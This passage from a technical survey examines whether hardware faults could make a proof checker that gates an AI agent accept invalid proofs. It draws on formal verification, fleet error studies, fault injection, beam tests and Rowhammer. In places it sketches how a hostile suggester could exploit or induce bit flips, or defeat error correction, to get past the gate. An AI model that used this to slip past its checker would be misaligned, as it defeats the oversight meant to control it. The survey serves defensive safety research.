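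The second device is a small server that can operate a garage door. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) proves that the server flips one bit of state in response to network messages with valid public-key authentication. The server resembles a proof-gated agent, but with a cryptographic check in place of a proof check. The theorem includes fixed limits on memory use, so the program cannot stop early for lack of memory. But its specification describes the device at the level of machine code, so the proof again assumes that the processor runs that code correctly.

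Neither theorem covers the relay or motor beyond the pin. Both also share Silver's limitation that a bit flip can take the hardware outside the model, after which the theorems no longer constrain what the pin does.

### Typed assembly language for soft errors

A theorem can still apply after a fault if its model of the machine includes faults. Researchers must then choose a fault model, a precise statement of which faults may occur and how many.

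*Fault-tolerant typed assembly language* (Perry, Mackey and colleagues, 2007) allows for one soft error per run, which may change the contents of a register to any value. The program does every computation twice, once in a green set of registers and once in a blue set. To write to memory, a green instruction places an address and a value in a queue. A blue instruction then supplies its own address and value, and the hardware performs the write only if they match. Jumps work in a similar way. If the two copies disagree, the machine stops and reports a fault.

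An optimising compiler may undo duplication by deleting one of two identical computations, so that a single error affects both copies of the result. Perry and colleagues therefore gave every value a type that includes a colour, green for one copy and blue for the other. A type checker rejects any program in which a blue result depends on a green value. They proved that every program that passes is fault-tolerant. If one error occurs, the program either writes exactly what it would have written without the error, or stops after writing a correct initial part of that output.

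This guarantee suits a proof-gated agent because the agent can treat a stop as a rejection. The slowdown was moderate, with protected programs taking about 34 per cent longer in the team's measurements. However, the scheme needs special instructions that ordinary processors lack, and it relies on error-correcting codes to protect memory.

### Skipped instructions in LAPSE

*LAPSE* (Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses Rocq, formerly called Coq, to prove fault tolerance for machine code on an ordinary instruction set, 32-bit RISC-V. In its fault model, the processor skips one instruction and continues with the next. Attackers can cause such skips by briefly disturbing a chip's power supply or clock.

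LAPSE translates the program's machine code into a simpler language with a formal meaning, then adds two imaginary registers that the program can't use. One holds the number of faults that may still occur, and the other counts the instructions since the last fault. Before each instruction, if the fault model permits a fault at that point, the program's meaning splits into two branches. In one, the instruction runs normally. In the other, it has no effect, and the number of remaining faults falls by one. Nothing determines which branch the machine takes, so a proof must cover both.

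Allowing for faults adds a lot of work to a proof. A proof about a program usually has invariants at chosen points and a separate goal for each path from one such point to the next. Averill and colleagues show a small program with four of these goals, which become twelve when an instruction may be skipped. In the worst case, the work grows by a factor of $n^k$ for $n$ instructions and $k$ faults, which is 10,000 for a hundred instructions and two faults.

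Duplicated instructions make the extra goals manageable. An instruction is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. If every instruction is idempotent and appears twice in a row, skipping one copy changes nothing. Many instructions need rewriting first. The instruction `addi a5,a5,1` adds one to register a5, so running it twice would add two. The protected program uses a spare register, t0:

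| Instruction | a5 | t0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | unknown |
| `addi t0,a5,1` | 7 | 8 |
| `addi t0,a5,1` | 7 | 8 |
| `mv a5,t0` | 8 | 8 |
| `mv a5,t0` | 8 | 8 |

If the processor skips any one of the four instructions, both registers still end up holding 8. On the paths with a skip, the program therefore soon returns to a state that the fault-free proof already handles. The user writes an ordinary proof, then packages its steps as a small program that LAPSE runs at the end of every path.

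The main test was a routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library that compares two strings of bytes and returns 0 if they are equal. For each pair of bytes, it computes their exclusive or, which is 0 only if the bytes match, and uses a bitwise "or" to combine the result with the earlier results in register a0. If it compares "cat" with "bat", the first letters differ, so a0 should become 1 and stay there. If the processor skips the "or" instruction for those letters, a0 remains 0. The other letters match, so the routine reports that the words are equal. A proof checker that made the same mistake when comparing two formulas could accept an invalid step.

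In the protected version, the second copy of the "or" instruction still records the difference. But the protection fails if the processor skips both copies in a row. If this happens at the second letters, register t0 still holds the exclusive or of "a" and "a", which is 0. The next instruction copies t0 into a0 and erases the difference recorded for the first letters. The third letters match, and the routine again reports that the words are equal.

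Averill and colleagues proved that the protected comparison routine is correct if the processor skips at most one instruction, anywhere in the run. A further proof allows two skips, provided they are not consecutive. They also proved, for at most one skip, the correctness of a BearSSL library routine that copies memory only if a control value is 1, and of a password checker that runs the comparison three times and takes a vote.

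For the comparison routine, an expert needed about an hour for the ordinary proof and 15 minutes for the version with faults. The password checker was much harder and took a less experienced user 12 hours. It cannot simply repeat each call to the comparison routine, because RISC-V uses the same register for a function's first argument and its result, so the second call would take the first call's result as its first argument. Both routines are short, and a complete proof checker makes many function calls.

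The fault model is also narrow. Averill and colleagues say that most apparent skips are corrupted instructions that happen to have no effect, and LAPSE does not cover corrupted instructions that do something else. The model therefore excludes the flipped bit that turned "jump if not equal" into "jump if equal" in the ARM example. It also excludes damaged registers, damaged memory and jumps to a wrong address. Allowing arbitrary changes to registers could create several hundred new goals at each step. Duplication also does not protect against a defective multiplier that gives the same wrong answer both times, and many real defects fit no simple fault model.

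### A provable lower bound on reliability

A theorem that assumes at most one fault does not show how likely a second fault is. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) introduced Rely, a programming language that includes probabilities in the proof. An engineer supplies the probability that each type of operation works correctly. The programmer states how reliable a result must be, and an automatic analysis tries to prove that the program meets this requirement.

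Suppose a program computes $v = a \times b + c$. It reads the three inputs from unreliable memory, multiplies, adds, and writes $v$ to reliable memory. If each of the three reads and two arithmetic operations works with probability $1-10^{-7}$, the analysis gives

$$R(v)\ \ge\ (1-10^{-7})^5\, R(a,b,c)\ \approx\ 0.9999995\, R(a,b,c).$$

$R(v)$ is the probability that $v$ has the value it would have on perfect hardware, and $R(a,b,c)$ is the probability that all three inputs are correct at the start. If $R(a,b,c)$ is 0.999, then $v$ is correct with probability at least about 0.9989995. The analysis works backwards from the result, replacing each variable with the variables used to compute it and multiplying by the reliability of the operations. For an "if" statement, the bound must hold for both branches and account for the chance that the program takes the wrong one.

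If a loop contains unreliable operations and has no limit on its number of repetitions, the analysis can only guarantee a reliability of zero for the values the loop changes. An agent that wanted a guarantee above zero for its proof checker would therefore have to limit the length of the proofs it accepts.

Suppose that checking a proof takes at most a million operations, each of which fails with probability $10^{-12}$. Rely's method gives a lower bound of about $1-10^{-6}$ on the probability that the verdict is correct, counting any incorrect value as a failure. The true rate of false acceptances should be much lower than $10^{-6}$, because many errors have no effect and others cause a crash or a false rejection.

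Its rules also don't account for duplication. If a program assigns the same value to a variable twice, the second assignment overwrites the first, and the bound is the same as for a single assignment. A theorem like LAPSE's could give a better bound. If all the faults were skipped instructions and the checker provably tolerated any single skip, a wrong verdict would require at least two skips. The probability of two or more in a million operations is about $5\times10^{-13}$, two million times smaller than $10^{-6}$.

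But this calculation, like Rely, assumes that faults are independent. Suppose the average of $10^{-12}$ comes entirely from one defective chip in every 2,000. On that chip, the probability of a fault is $2\times10^{-9}$ per operation, and the probability of at least two during a check is about $2\times10^{-6}$. The average over all chips is then $10^{-9}$, which is 2,000 times the previous figure. An attacker who deliberately skips instructions would violate the assumption more completely. The proof can combine the probabilities correctly, but their values and the independence of the faults have to be established outside it.

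### Provably compliant hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that many kinds of dangerous machines, including drones, DNA synthesisers and the processors that run AI, contain secure hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before the machine can act. They call this "provably compliant hardware" and compare its guarantees to laws of physics, arguing that it could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. They expect the checking to take little computation, and mention a proof checker of only 300 lines of Python.

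Their list of open problems includes much of the hardware theory this requires. They want a mathematical framework that treats a physical device as an approximate computation and bounds the error. They also call for formal models of tamper detection, in which a device erases its secret keys when sensors for temperature, radiation, electric fields or other signals detect an attack. They want chips to be easy to inspect for hidden flaws. In one known attack, a rare instruction gradually charges a tiny capacitor added to the chip, and the charged capacitor opens a back door. They also want a network of these devices to keep working when some fail, an idea they trace to John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts.

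Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is indispensable. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some violation of it, which a powerful adversary may find. This argument applies to a finite model of the computer. A proof excludes only the violations that the model can represent, and the usual models leave out Rowhammer.

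In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects, much as Fetzer did, that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physical systems allow only estimates. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but this gave no assurance against a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. According to one analysis he cites, programming failures make up only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure for Mars missions.

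Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. A manufacturing defect or a deliberate back door might make its transistors and wires differ from the design. Checking every detail might require taking the machine apart, and he concludes that guarantees about physical machines would need intensive and continuous inspection. This objection applies directly to Silver, because its theorem is about a Verilog description and doesn't prove that the factory built a given chip to match it.

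Omohundro replied that people generally cannot prevent physical failures, but they can bound the probability of failure, limit the damage and make failures harder for an adversary to cause. He also argued that trustworthy records of how a component was made and maintained would help buyers know what they have. For hardware, this concedes much of Dickson's point, because a bound on the probability of failure is weaker than a proof that failure is impossible. The bound is still worth having, but it depends on measured failure rates as well as on mathematics.

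Their remaining disagreement is about how much physics a formal model can usefully include. Omohundro suggested in 2024 that fully solving Rowhammer would probably require a model of the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip. Engineers might use it to identify all dangerous memory access patterns and automatically rewrite programs to avoid them. This would be a large improvement on today's partial defences, but the model could include only known effects, and *ColumnDisturb* reported a new one in 2025.

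## Errors counted in machines in service

Counting failures in working machines requires no model of the physics behind them. When a memory cell returns a wrong bit, the error log records it whether the cause was a neutron, a weak capacitor or an undiscovered effect. Large data centres run enough machines to measure failure rates that the owner of one machine could not, and several operators have published their findings since 2021.

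### Hales's soft-error calculation

Mathematicians often object to computer proofs on the ground that a cosmic ray might flip a bit halfway through. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, worked out how many flips to expect in a real case. His example is the character table of $E_8$, a huge table of data about an unusually intricate symmetry group. The calculation took 77 hours and needed 64 gigabytes of memory, which is 512,000 megabits. Hales assumed a soft-error rate of 1,000 FIT per megabit, a figure he took from a memory company's 2004 white paper. The expected number of flips is then

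$$\frac{10^3\ \text{errors}}{10^9\ \text{hours}\cdot\text{Mbit}}\times 512{,}000\ \text{Mbit}\times 77\ \text{hours}\approx 39.4.$$

The expected number of soft errors grows in proportion to running time. Proof assistants are slow because they are methodical, so Hales concluded that a calculation inside one can be much more likely to suffer a soft error than the same calculation outside it. At his rate, a checker that uses 100 megabytes for 1.4 milliseconds would average about 3 bit flips in ten billion checks. A checker that uses the same amount of memory but needs a week for a long proof would average 0.13 flips per check.

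Hales mentions that the $E_8$ calculation had by then been repeated about five times with identical results. If 39 flips had altered the numbers in each run, the results would almost certainly have differed. Perhaps error correction repaired the flips, or they occurred in unused memory, or there were far fewer than 39.

In 1989 the mathematician C. W. H. Lam completed a computer search showing that a finite projective plane of order 10, a certain arrangement of points and lines, does not exist. The search took about 2,000 hours on a Cray supercomputer. Lam was unwilling to call the result a proof because of possible programming mistakes and soft errors. Nobody had verified it independently when Hales wrote.

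### Memory errors with and without correction

MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona, had more than 25,000 memory modules with a strong error-correcting code. In *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024) studied its logs from 2014 to 2016. The logs cover 2 trillion megabyte-hours (one megabyte-hour is a megabyte in use for an hour). The code corrected 4.5 million errors and detected 71 that it could not correct. Corrected errors came at about 280 FIT per megabit, a little over a quarter of Hales's rate. At these rates, his run would have had about 11 corrected errors, and one such run in 5,700 would have had an error that the code could not correct.

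Mont-Blanc, an experimental machine built in the same city from mobile-phone chips, had no error correction. When a node was idle, a program filled about three gigabytes of the node's memory with a known value, read it back on the next pass and logged every mismatch. The program logged 25 million errors in 135 million megabyte-hours. At that average rate, Hales's run would have had about 900,000 errors.

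That number counts every mismatch, and a single broken cell can produce a new one on every pass, so it does not measure the rate of cosmic-ray strikes. Engineers therefore distinguish a fault, the underlying flaw or event, from the errors it causes. MareNostrum's errors also came in bursts. A typical hour had at most 100, but a few hours had about 10,000.

*Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives more recent fault rates for DDR4 server memory. It corrects the team's earlier results, which were wrong because their software had misread some error addresses. It reports 72 faults per billion hours in each memory chip from one manufacturer and 96 in each chip from another. Probably only 39 and 28 per cent of these, respectively, were transient. Lasting faults were therefore probably more common than transient ones in this memory,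 whereas Hales had cited a 2004 estimate that lasting failures were ten times rarer than soft errors.

If a server holds 64 gigabytes in 72 such chips, including those for check bits, the different counts give the following expectations for a 77-hour run:

| Basis of the estimate | What it counts | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Hales's assumed rate | Flipped bits | 39 |
| Mont-Blanc, no correction | Errors | about 900,000 |
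| MareNostrum 3 | Corrected errors | 11 |
| MareNostrum 3 | Uncorrected errors | 0.0002 |
| DDR4 | New faults of all kinds | 0.0004 to 0.0005 |
| DDR4 | New faults, probably transient | 0.00015 |

On the DDR4 figures, Hales's rate is too high by a factor of roughly 250,000. The true gap may be a little smaller, since the log doesn't record flips that a program overwrites before anything reads them, though such flips are harmless.

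Boixaderas and colleagues also tested directly whether cosmic rays affected the error rate. They compared both machines' errors with readings from a neutron detector in Guadalajara, Spain, running more than 12 million correlation tests across different manufacturers, racks and lengths of time. They found no sign of an effect. The tests could have missed a small one, because neutron counts changed only moderately during the study and errors from bad cells could have hidden it. Both machines also stood only about 100 metres above sea level, and soft errors are more common at higher altitudes. Hales notes that the same calculation has about three times as many soft errors in Denver as in Boston.

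How much the remaining faults matter depends on the error-correcting code. About 23 per cent of the DDR4 faults affected more than one bit. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 17 to 23 faults per billion chip-hours would cause uncorrectable errors with a code that corrects single flips and detects double ones, and zero with a stronger scheme called Chipkill. The zero estimate covers only faults within one chip, and two chips can still fail together. *RAMPART* (2023) describes how DDR5 servers implement Chipkill with two check chips for every eight data chips, which lets the memory controller repair any number of wrong bits from one chip. Many servers also read through all their memory at least once a day and correct the errors they find, so that single flips don't build up.

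A log of corrected and uncorrected errors also omits any error that the error-correcting code missed. Mont-Blanc's test program could detect such errors because it compared each memory cell with its expected contents. Even so, everyday memory faults probably pose little risk to a proof-gated agent with Chipkill memory, though this conclusion doesn't cover bit flips that someone induces on purpose.

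### The first reports of defective processors

Memory is relatively easy to check because the data read should match the data written. A multiplier computes a new value, so it can't be checked this way, and often nothing on the chip checks its result. Boyle, Vunnam and colleagues (2022), at Meta, explain that silent errors arise when a defect affects a part of the circuit that has no checking logic. The defect can produce a single wrong bit or cause the processor to execute the wrong instructions.

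The first public reports gave only rough numbers. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported that for every several thousand machines, Google was finding a few "mercurial" processor cores, which occasionally compute wrong answers. Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) described hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. In one case, a machine sometimes miscalculated a file's size as zero, causing a database to lose files. A proof checker could fail in much the same way if the processor made one wrong calculation and the checker then acted correctly on the result.

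Wang, Zhang and colleagues published the first precise rate of silent data corruption in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023). Over 32 months, they tested more than a million processors at Alibaba with 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. They found that 361 per million corrupted data silently, and the manufacturer confirmed every one. The rate ranged from 8 to 929 per million across processor designs, and newer designs were no better.

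The team studied 27 of the faulty processors closely. About half had only one defective core, and in the rest every core was defective. The team then repeated each test that a processor had failed. Some combinations of test and processor produced an error about every 100 minutes, and others produced hundreds per minute.

Temperature explained some of the puzzles. On one processor, a certain test failed only above 59°C, which is well within the permitted range but hotter than the chip's idle temperature of about 45°C. Days of testing below 59°C produced no failures. On another processor, test Y failed only after test X, because X left the chip hot. An agent's owner who tests a chip in a cool laboratory may therefore learn little about how the chip will behave in a warm control cabinet.

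### Google's test escapes

The most detailed account of a large fleet is a 2025 paper by Mitra and colleagues. They estimate that about 5,000 processors and other computing chips per million have manufacturing defects that the factory missed, and that about 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. The other defective chips presumably cause only visible failures, such as crashes and reported hardware errors, or haven't yet been given a test that exposes a silent error.

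The figure of 5,000 per million comes from the number of chips that Google replaced. Google sent fewer than 10 per cent of them back for detailed analysis, and the manufacturer could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent of those it received. Some of these may have been sound, for example because Google returned a group of chips without knowing which was defective. But even if 36 per cent of all the replaced chips were sound, 3,200 per million would remain, well above the 500 that the industry regards as the upper limit.

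The researchers call the figure of 1,000 per million a lower bound because their tests are not thorough enough to find every bad chip. The rate varies from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of server, but they warn against reading much into the differences, since some types had been in service longer and some had better tests. Alibaba's rate of 361 per million is within this range. The blog Computer Architecture Today also gives a rate of about one in a thousand, and reports that manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips but close to zero in chips for cars. An agent's designer might therefore prefer automotive chips, although the manufacturers' figures are targets rather than measured rates.

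Google ran many tests on processors known to corrupt data and counted the wrong outputs. The median was 820,000 per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. To see whether ordinary programs produced fewer errors, Google also added checks to thousands of AI training jobs on defective accelerators. The checks covered 1 per cent of the jobs' running time, and the median was 916,000 per billion hours.

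At the processors' median error rate, a 1.4-millisecond proof check on a defective chip has about one chance in three billion of containing a wrong output. An agent checking ten proofs a second would get a wrong output about once every ten years. But if its checker produced errors as often as the worst test on one of Alibaba's worst processors, 100 a minute, about one check in 430 would contain an error.

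Google mostly found its defective machines after putting them to work. For one widely used type of server, the breakdown was:

| How Google found the defect | Share | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine ran any workload | 12% | 479 |
| Later tests, during quiet periods or out of service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

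So 88 per cent of the defects surfaced after deployment, even though the first row represents several days of testing. Alibaba, by contrast, reported finding 90 per cent before production. The two figures probably measure different things. Alibaba counted only faults that its test programs could find, and engineers found almost two-thirds of those when they retested machines after reinstalling their software. Google also counted defects that no test had caught but that later caused visible problems, so its figure better shows how far a new machine's test results can be trusted. If those tests find 12 per cent of silent defects too, passing them lowers the chance that a chip is bad only from 1,000 per million to about 880.

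Someone who owns one computer also lacks Google's other ways of finding defects. Meta (2025) reports that silent errors can go unnoticed for long periods unless they cause significant deviations. One invalid proof accepted among thousands of valid ones might cause no such deviation until an action based on it goes wrong.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Vavelidou and colleagues argue that defective chips pass so many tests because the most troublesome defects don't always produce the same error. They distinguish three kinds of error. With a consistent error, an instruction always gives the same wrong answer for particular inputs. With an inconsistent error, the same instruction with the same inputs gives different answers at different times, depending on what else the chip is doing. With an unresponsive error, no answer arrives in time, which for a proof-gated agent amounts to a crash.

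A tester can find a consistent error by trying enough inputs. To find an inconsistent one, the tester must also recreate the right conditions, such as the preceding instructions, the contents of the caches and the voltages in the circuit. There are far too many combinations to try them all.

ITHICA is a tool that turns an ordinary program into a test by duplicating many of its instructions and comparing the two answers, so it doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. Its developers ran these tests on more than 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of service because they had behaved suspiciously or failed a test, and found defects in 100 of them. Because these servers were already under suspicion, the result doesn't give a failure rate for Google's whole fleet, which has several million servers.

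The results support the argument about inconsistency. In one comparison, ITHICA's checks found 39 per cent more defective servers than the checks already built into the same test programs. The built-in checks, which can also catch consistent errors, found only six servers that ITHICA missed. In 24 per cent of the cases in a closely studied group, both copies of an instruction gave different wrong answers.

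That group began as 20 servers that had each failed at least one test by Google or the manufacturer. Six of them passed every test in the study. The team tested each of the other 14 for over 2,000 hours, and their errors were hard to reproduce. A faulty integer, comparison or memory instruction failed at fewer than 6 per cent of the places where it appeared in the test programs, and often at fewer than 1 per cent. When the researchers ran a failing instruction by itself in a loop for 100 hours, using inputs on which it had failed before, only one server repeated its error.

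On another server, the processor stored a value and read it back correctly twice. The error appeared only on the third read, after an instruction had cleared the value from the cache and forced the processor to fetch it from main memory. The researchers point out that error-correcting codes may not cover every movement of data through a complicated memory system.

Vavelidou and colleagues also disagree with some other fleet studies about where the defects are. SEVI, another 2026 study, tested only vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. It analysed 18 defective servers from a pool of more than 2,500 and identified the vector multiplier as the vulnerable part. In the ITHICA data, 31 of the 46 servers that made errors in vector instructions also made errors in other instructions, which a study of vector instructions alone would miss. The objection is a good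 one, but ITHICA can't locate the defects either, because software has access only to an instruction's result and not to the circuits that produced it.

### Defects that appear later

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors that ByteDance had used to train language models. Engineers found only a quarter of the defects before deployment, and 40 per cent surfaced about a year after it. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective devices. When the team repeated the exact computations that had gone wrong, some devices failed every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million repetitions.

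The researchers blame ageing, whereas Google's team attributes most late failures to weak spots left by manufacturing. Late discovery alone can't settle this, because a defect may have been there from the start without any program triggering it. ByteDance's low success rate with standard tests makes that quite plausible. But its engineers also saw error rates rise once a device started to fail, which suggests that something was deteriorating. In either case, testing a device only at purchase is not enough.

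Two of the team's other findings would complicate an agent's attempts to monitor itself. The number of memory errors a device reported was unrelated to its silent computing errors, so a clean memory log is not evidence that its arithmetic is correct. Extra checks can also hide a fault. When the team added detailed monitoring to two defective devices, their error rates fell, apparently because the monitoring changed the timing of the work.

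### From wrong outputs to wrong verdicts

None of these studies ran a proof checker, and error rates depend heavily on the kind of program. In the ITHICA data, floating-point and vector instructions produced 92.9 per cent of the errors, and floating-point instructions went wrong about a million times as often as instructions that read or write memory. A proof checker does little floating-point arithmetic. It mostly reads symbols from memory, compares them and branches on the result, so it may be much safer than the median figures suggest.

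Still, the instructions that a checker needs do go wrong. The test programs contained comparison instructions at 3,968 places. On one of the 14 closely studied servers, 12 of these places produced errors, and on another server, one did. The first server made 17 wrong comparisons in all, while a different server got about 20 billion vector multiplications wrong. A misdirected branch is the error that could make a checker swap accept and reject. ITHICA's check on conditional branches found none on the 14 servers but flagged some in the larger pool.

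In the Alibaba data, the wrong bits in floating-point numbers were mostly in the less significant digits, so the answers were only slightly off. In data that did not represent numbers, errors occurred about equally often in every position. A proof checker's symbols are non-numerical data, and one wrong symbol makes a formula a different formula. Wang and colleagues also found that a given test on a given processor tended to flip the same bits repeatedly, so a hostile suggester that learned the pattern might be able to design proofs that exploit it.

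The published rates imply a very wide range for how often a proof checker on a defective chip would make an error. At Google's median rate, it would make one about every 51 days of continuous checking. If its instructions were a million times more reliable, it would make one roughly every 140,000 years. Only some of those errors would change a verdict, and fewer still would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Researchers could narrow the range by running a proof checker on processors known to be defective and feeding it invalid proofs. Google has such processors, and ITHICA can instrument almost any program that compiles with LLVM.

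## Experiments that cause faults on purpose

At ordinary fault rates, a researcher could watch a non-defective computer check proofs for years without seeing an error. Many researchers therefore cause faults deliberately and record what happens.

### Flipping bits in software

In a fault-injection experiment, a researcher runs a program, flips a bit partway through, and compares the output with that of a fault-free run. *FastFlip* (2024) calls errors that leave the output unchanged "masked".

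Some experiments test every possible bit flip, and others test a random sample. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated processor that runs about 600,000 instructions per second. At that speed, a proof check of three million instructions would take five seconds. Flipping each bit of one 64-bit register after each instruction, one flip per run, would take about 30 years. A sample of 10,000 runs would take 14 hours, but it would probably miss the dangerous flips if they were only one in a million of those possible.

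The outcome depends on which part of the processor fails. Chatzopoulos and colleagues expect lasting faults in registers, instruction caches and control logic to crash most programs, because they disrupt the sequence of instructions. Faults in floating-point and vector units are much more likely to corrupt the output silently, since those units mostly handle data. Integer arithmetic falls in between because programs use it both for data and to calculate addresses and conditions. *CHAOS* (2026), which simulated flips of several bits at once, likewise found that faults in registers and first-level caches overwhelmingly caused crashes.

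This helps a proof-gated agent slightly, because the agent can treat a crash as a rejection. The operating system may help too. *Evaluating the Impact of Hardware Faults on Program Execution* (2022) reports fewer silent corruptions under seL4 than under Linux when bits were flipped in the same kinds of program.

But artificial flips can give misleading results. *Hardware Versus Software Fault Injection of Modern Undervolted SRAMs* (2019) compared them with real flips in on-chip memory running at too low a voltage. The two methods gave similar rates of masked errors but different proportions of crashes and silent corruption among the remaining errors, and those proportions are what an agent's designer most needs to know.

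### Chips in particle beams

Fault injection flips bits deliberately, so it can't show how often they flip on their own. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the results may be unrealistic if the researcher picks the wrong faults to inject. A particle beam avoids both problems because it irradiates the whole chip while a program runs.

Cher, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Soft Error Resiliency of BlueGene/Q Compute Chip through Hardware Proton Irradiation*, put the processor of an IBM supercomputer in a proton beam at Massachusetts General Hospital. They shielded the memory and power supply with lead bricks and plexiglass. At sea level in New York, about 13 neutrons with enough energy to cause soft errors pass through each square centimetre per hour. The beam delivered about 10 billion protons, 775 million times as many particles,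 so an hour in the beam equalled roughly 88,000 years of natural exposure there.

This processor corrects single flips in its registers and caches. Cher and colleagues used the number of corrections to predict that a machine about the size of the Sequoia supercomputer would correct one flip every 1.5 days. The main first-level instruction and data caches were the same size, but the instruction cache logged far more errors. Programs replace the contents of the data cache more often, which overwrites many flips before anything reads them.

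The team also flipped register bits with a debugger, bypassing the hardware's error correction. They warn that the share of runs that ended in each outcome can't be used directly as a silent-corruption rate for any real machine, because working hardware would have corrected many of the flips.

To turn a beam test into a failure rate, engineers first divide the number of errors by the number of particles per square centimetre. The result, called the cross-section, is the area of an imaginary target that causes an error whenever a particle hits it. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) measured it for a small processor in a British neutron beam. If $10^{11}$ neutrons per square centimetre caused 60 wrong outputs, the cross-section would be $6\times10^{-10}$ square centimetres. Multiplying by New York's 12.9 neutrons per square centimetre per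 hour would give $7.7\times10^{-9}$ wrong outputs per hour, or 7.7 FIT. That figure covers only soft errors, not manufacturing defects.

### From a fault rate to a false-acceptance rate

Beam tests and fault injection work well together. In *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020), researchers ran programs in a neutron beam that repeated a single type of graphics-processor instruction, and measured how often it went wrong and in what way. Fault injection can then show how often such an error changes a particular program's output. For a proof checker that is examining an invalid proof, the calculation would be

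$$\lambda_{FA}=\sum_i \lambda_i\,q_i.$$

$\lambda_i$ is the rate at which instructions of type $i$ give wrong results, $q_i$ is the share of those errors that make the checker accept the proof, and $\lambda_{FA}$ is the resulting rate of false acceptances. If comparisons gave wrong results at 10 FIT and one error in a thousand led to acceptance, comparisons would contribute 0.01 FIT to $\lambda_{FA}$.

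Nobody appears to have published a measurement of $q_i$ for any proof checker, or for the simpler programs that check proofs from SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Without these shares, nobody can convert a fault rate into a false-acceptance rate.

A standard fault-injection study gives a program normal input, which for a checker would be a valid proof, but this experiment would need invalid proofs. The number of mistakes in each proof also matters. If a proof has a thousand unrelated mistakes, a single wrong comparison will hide only one of them. If it has one mistake, and ten of the three million instructions in the check determine whether the checker detects it, a randomly timed register error has about one chance in 300,000 of occurring during those ten. A bit flip in the checker's stored code could be worse, because it would affect every later use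 of the altered instruction.

The closest experiment involves a type checker. Java programs run inside a virtual machine, which first checks that an untrusted program follows rules about data types. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, wrote a program that obeyed the rules but arranged its data so that a random memory error would probably let it take over the virtual machine. They then flipped random bits anywhere in the memory of a computer running IBM's virtual machine. Of 3,032 flips, 998 let the program take over, about 400 caused a crash, and the remaining 54 per cent had neither effect.

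A flip that landed in the program's own data had about a 70 per cent chance of allowing a takeover. By comparison, an earlier study found that a random error in the code of ssh, a program for secure remote access, compromised its security only about 0.1 per cent of the time. The ratio of 700 is only a rough guide because the two figures concern different kinds of memory. Still, a rate of harmful outcomes measured with ordinary inputs could be far too low for inputs from a hostile suggester.

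Govindavajhala and Appel say that their technique also applies to proof-carrying code. A proof-gated agent is less exposed in one way, because a proof is only data, whereas the Java program kept running after the check and could wait for an error. But if the suggester keeps running on the same machine, it might cause errors as well as wait for them.

### Falling Rowhammer thresholds

The charge in a DRAM cell leaks away even without Rowhammer, so the memory controller has to refresh every row at least every 64 milliseconds in DDR4 and every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Rowhammer speeds up the leak, but it flips a bit only if a nearby row is opened often enough between two refreshes. The affected cells are usually in the adjacent rows, though *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024) reports that flips can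 occur two rows away.

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations, or openings of a row, that flips a bit nearby. The same paper lists the lowest and highest published thresholds for three types of memory:

| Type of memory | Activations needed to flip a bit |
|---|---|
| DDR3 | 22,400 to 139,000 |
| DDR4 | 10,000 to 17,500 |
| LPDDR4, used in phones | 4,800 to 9,000 |

The threshold fell from 139,000 activations in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, a factor of 29, mainly because cells got smaller. One activation takes about 50 nanoseconds, so 139,000 take 7 milliseconds and 4,800 take a quarter of a millisecond. *PRACtical* (2025) predicts that thresholds will drop further.

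How easy a memory module is to disturb depends on its built-in defences as well as on the threshold of its cells. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 DDR4 server modules made by SK Hynix. They flipped bits in all 30 on a test board, but in only 24 when the modules were in a server. The six that resisted had the lowest average thresholds, at 18,000 to 19,000 activations, compared with 28,000 to 66,000 for the others. These six were made in 2020 and 2021 and used a different version of the built-in defence.

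### Servers and desktops with error correction

The Intel servers in that study use a code similar to Chipkill, which can repair a single faulty chip. But Kamadan and colleagues found that two valid code words can differ in as few as four bits. Two flips in different chips can therefore look like two flips in a third chip. The controller then changes two correct bits in the third chip, leaving four wrong bits. Four flips in the right places can turn one valid code word into another, so the controller detects no error.

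The team first produced bit flips that got past the error correction without crashing the server, which took about two and a half hours. They then flipped bits in a public key that the server used to check digital signatures, and the server accepted signatures that the original key's owner had not made.

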